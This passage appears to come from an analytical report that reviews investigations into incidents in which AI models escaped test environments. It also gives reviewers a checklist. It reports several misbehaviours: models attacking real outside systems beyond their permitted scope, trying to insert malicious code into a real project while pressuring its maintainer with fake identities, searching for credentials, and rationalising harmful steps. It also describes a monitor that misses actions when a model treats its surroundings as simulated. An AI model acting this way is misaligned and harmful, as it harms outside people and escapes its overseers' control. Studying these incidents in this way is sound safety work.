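Anthropic had the evidence to identify the hazard since January, when the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. According to Anthropic, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. When it did look for incidents, it found three in about a day, which suggests the evidence was not hard to find. But by then it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, and any judgment of what it should have noticed in January needs to allow for that.

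The contribution finding is a simple application of the but-for test. It would be wrong only if the models would have broken out of a sealed environment anyway, as OpenAI's did by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic reports that the Claude models used an open path and basic techniques, so there is little reason to think they would have escaped a sealed environment.

### Did the models' dispositions exist apart from the incidents?

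A testable description of the models' disposition is that a model that can't finish a task within its limits keeps trying by acting against outside systems, despite signs that those systems are real or off limits. The evidence for this differs considerably between the four models.

| Model | Evidence apart from its own breach | Did the disposition exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A separate UK government test, and severely harmful actions in 82% of simulated exercises | Yes, with high confidence |
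| Opus 4.7 | Severely harmful actions in 22% of simulated exercises | Probably, but the four runs in the incident do much of the proving |
| Internal research model | Only single-turn reruns of two other models' transcripts | Undetermined as a general tendency |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The released version took such actions in 21% of simulated exercises, but it is a different version | Undetermined |

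The UK AI Security Institute's test is the best independent evidence about Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the misconfiguration can't explain what happened. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most detailed case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

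Later experiments on that case make the September result look less reassuring. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model started the attack in 83% of reruns, but in 13% when it was first warned about harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of reruns, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. An explicit statement may therefore work only if it comes early enough.

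The simulated exercises are weaker evidence. Anthropic designed them after the incidents, and an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way. Nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions.

Mythos 5 also tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of simulated coding tasks, so the behaviour wasn't limited to hacking exercises. Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but the accompanying chart shows a rate of 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

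### Who knew about the dispositions?

Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. These were warnings of similar behaviour, but under different conditions and with less serious harm. They support a finding that Anthropic knew its models sometimes rationalised their actions and took reckless steps, but they do not show that it knew the models would attack outsiders for hours.

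Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the model's system card can't be evidence that Anthropic had received a warning before the January breach. The UK test ran in late July, so it helps show that the disposition existed but isn't evidence of what Anthropic knew earlier.

The Decoder reports another possible warning. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some involved escapes from test environments. Anthropic had contributed models and non-public information to the report. An investigator would need to check which incidents involved Claude and when Anthropic learned of them.

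Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This supports a finding that the company did not recognise how severe the misalignment was, though the evidence is the company's own account.

Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of exercises that taught models to respect limits and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the decision a mistake. The lower scores were weak evidence at the time that the released version was less well aligned, but it would be hindsight to say that Anthropic therefore knew the breach would happen.

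### Would the breaches have happened without them?

Comparing the model with another real model in the same position is more informative than comparing it with an imagined one that always stops when a target might be real. With the imagined model, the disposition contributed to the breach by definition. Anthropic gave several real models the transcript up to a decisive moment and sampled one more turn. The table shows roughly how often each went ahead.

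| Transcript | Original model | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 15% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | 18% | 52% |
| Internal research model | Nearly 100% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

For the Mythos 5 transcript, both newer models went ahead much less often. But a model that refuses once may still go ahead at a later decision. If Mythos 5.1 faced ten such decisions and had an independent 15% chance of going ahead at each, it would do so at least once in about 80% of runs.

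The simulated exercises avoid this problem because they measured whole runs. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of them, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The formula for the probability of causation gives 60% with Mythos 5.1 as the comparison and 85% with Sonnet 5. A civil court could accept either figure, but only the second meets the ATSB's threshold of 66%, so the result under that threshold depends on which model is used for comparison.

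The 60% figure is probably too low for this purpose, because Mythos 5.1 still has some of the disposition that investigators are trying to remove. It seems fair to find that the disposition probably contributed to the Mythos 5 breach. Confidence in this finding should be moderate, because the calculation assumes that simulated rates carry over to the real incident.

Opus 4.7's failure to check its permission probably contributed too. Adding a notice that it lacked permission cut its actions sharply, but that rerun tested the effect of the notice rather than of a more careful model. For the internal research model, the answer depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos 5.1 would often have declined to attack, while Opus 5 would almost always have gone ahead. "Undetermined" is the right entry for that model and for the early Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has examined much less closely.

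The reason newer models do better is also unsettled. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in a later Anthropic test, the company's newest models misused what they found outside their test environments much less often than Mythos 5 did, but more often suspected they were being tested.

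### Other hazards that belong in the report

A report that covered only the connection and the dispositions would omit a hazard that may have been easier to fix. Two of the models had lost access to their assigned targets and could not end the task. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but an error in the harness prevented it. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with a permitted way to stop, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The lack of a way to stop therefore probably contributed to that model's breach.

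The Canadian form is useful for describing a weakness in monitoring that Anthropic found while testing its safeguards on the transcripts. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic had not been running this monitor on Irregular's exercises, so the weakness played no part in the breach and does not meet the Canadian definition of a risk finding, which covers conditions present in the accident. The finding can still be written in the same form: if a monitor relies on a model's description of its surroundings, it may allow harmful actions whenever that description is wrong.

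### Who has checked Anthropic's account?

Anthropic investigated its own models, chose the experiments and wrote the conclusions. But it also published evidence against its earlier position and released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study. The UK institute's report supports the finding about Mythos 5, although the institute was examining a test it had run itself.

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its results by early December 2026.

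Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for those results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a company risk report using only that document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's report of 5 November concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

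### A checklist for reviewers

1. Check that each finding names one hazard, in terms that a test could refute.
2. Cross out all the evidence that exists only because of the incident. If nothing is left to show that the hazard existed, ask whether the event could have happened without it.
3. For each claim about knowledge, look for a named party, a date and a document. Compare the date with that of the particular incident.
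4. Find out what the investigators compared the incident with, and whether another reasonable comparison would change the finding.
5. Treat a model's explanation of its own behaviour as a claim, and look for an experiment that could have contradicted it.
6. Ask how the investigators searched for incidents and what the search could have missed.
7. Compare the text with the charts, and check for later corrections. Anthropic's September assessment first said that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems, and a correction the next day reduced this to one.
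8. Find out who set the scope, who could veto or redact the report, and whether the people harmed saw a draft.
9. Make sure that "undetermined" hazards remain in the report, with a note of the evidence that would settle them and who has it.
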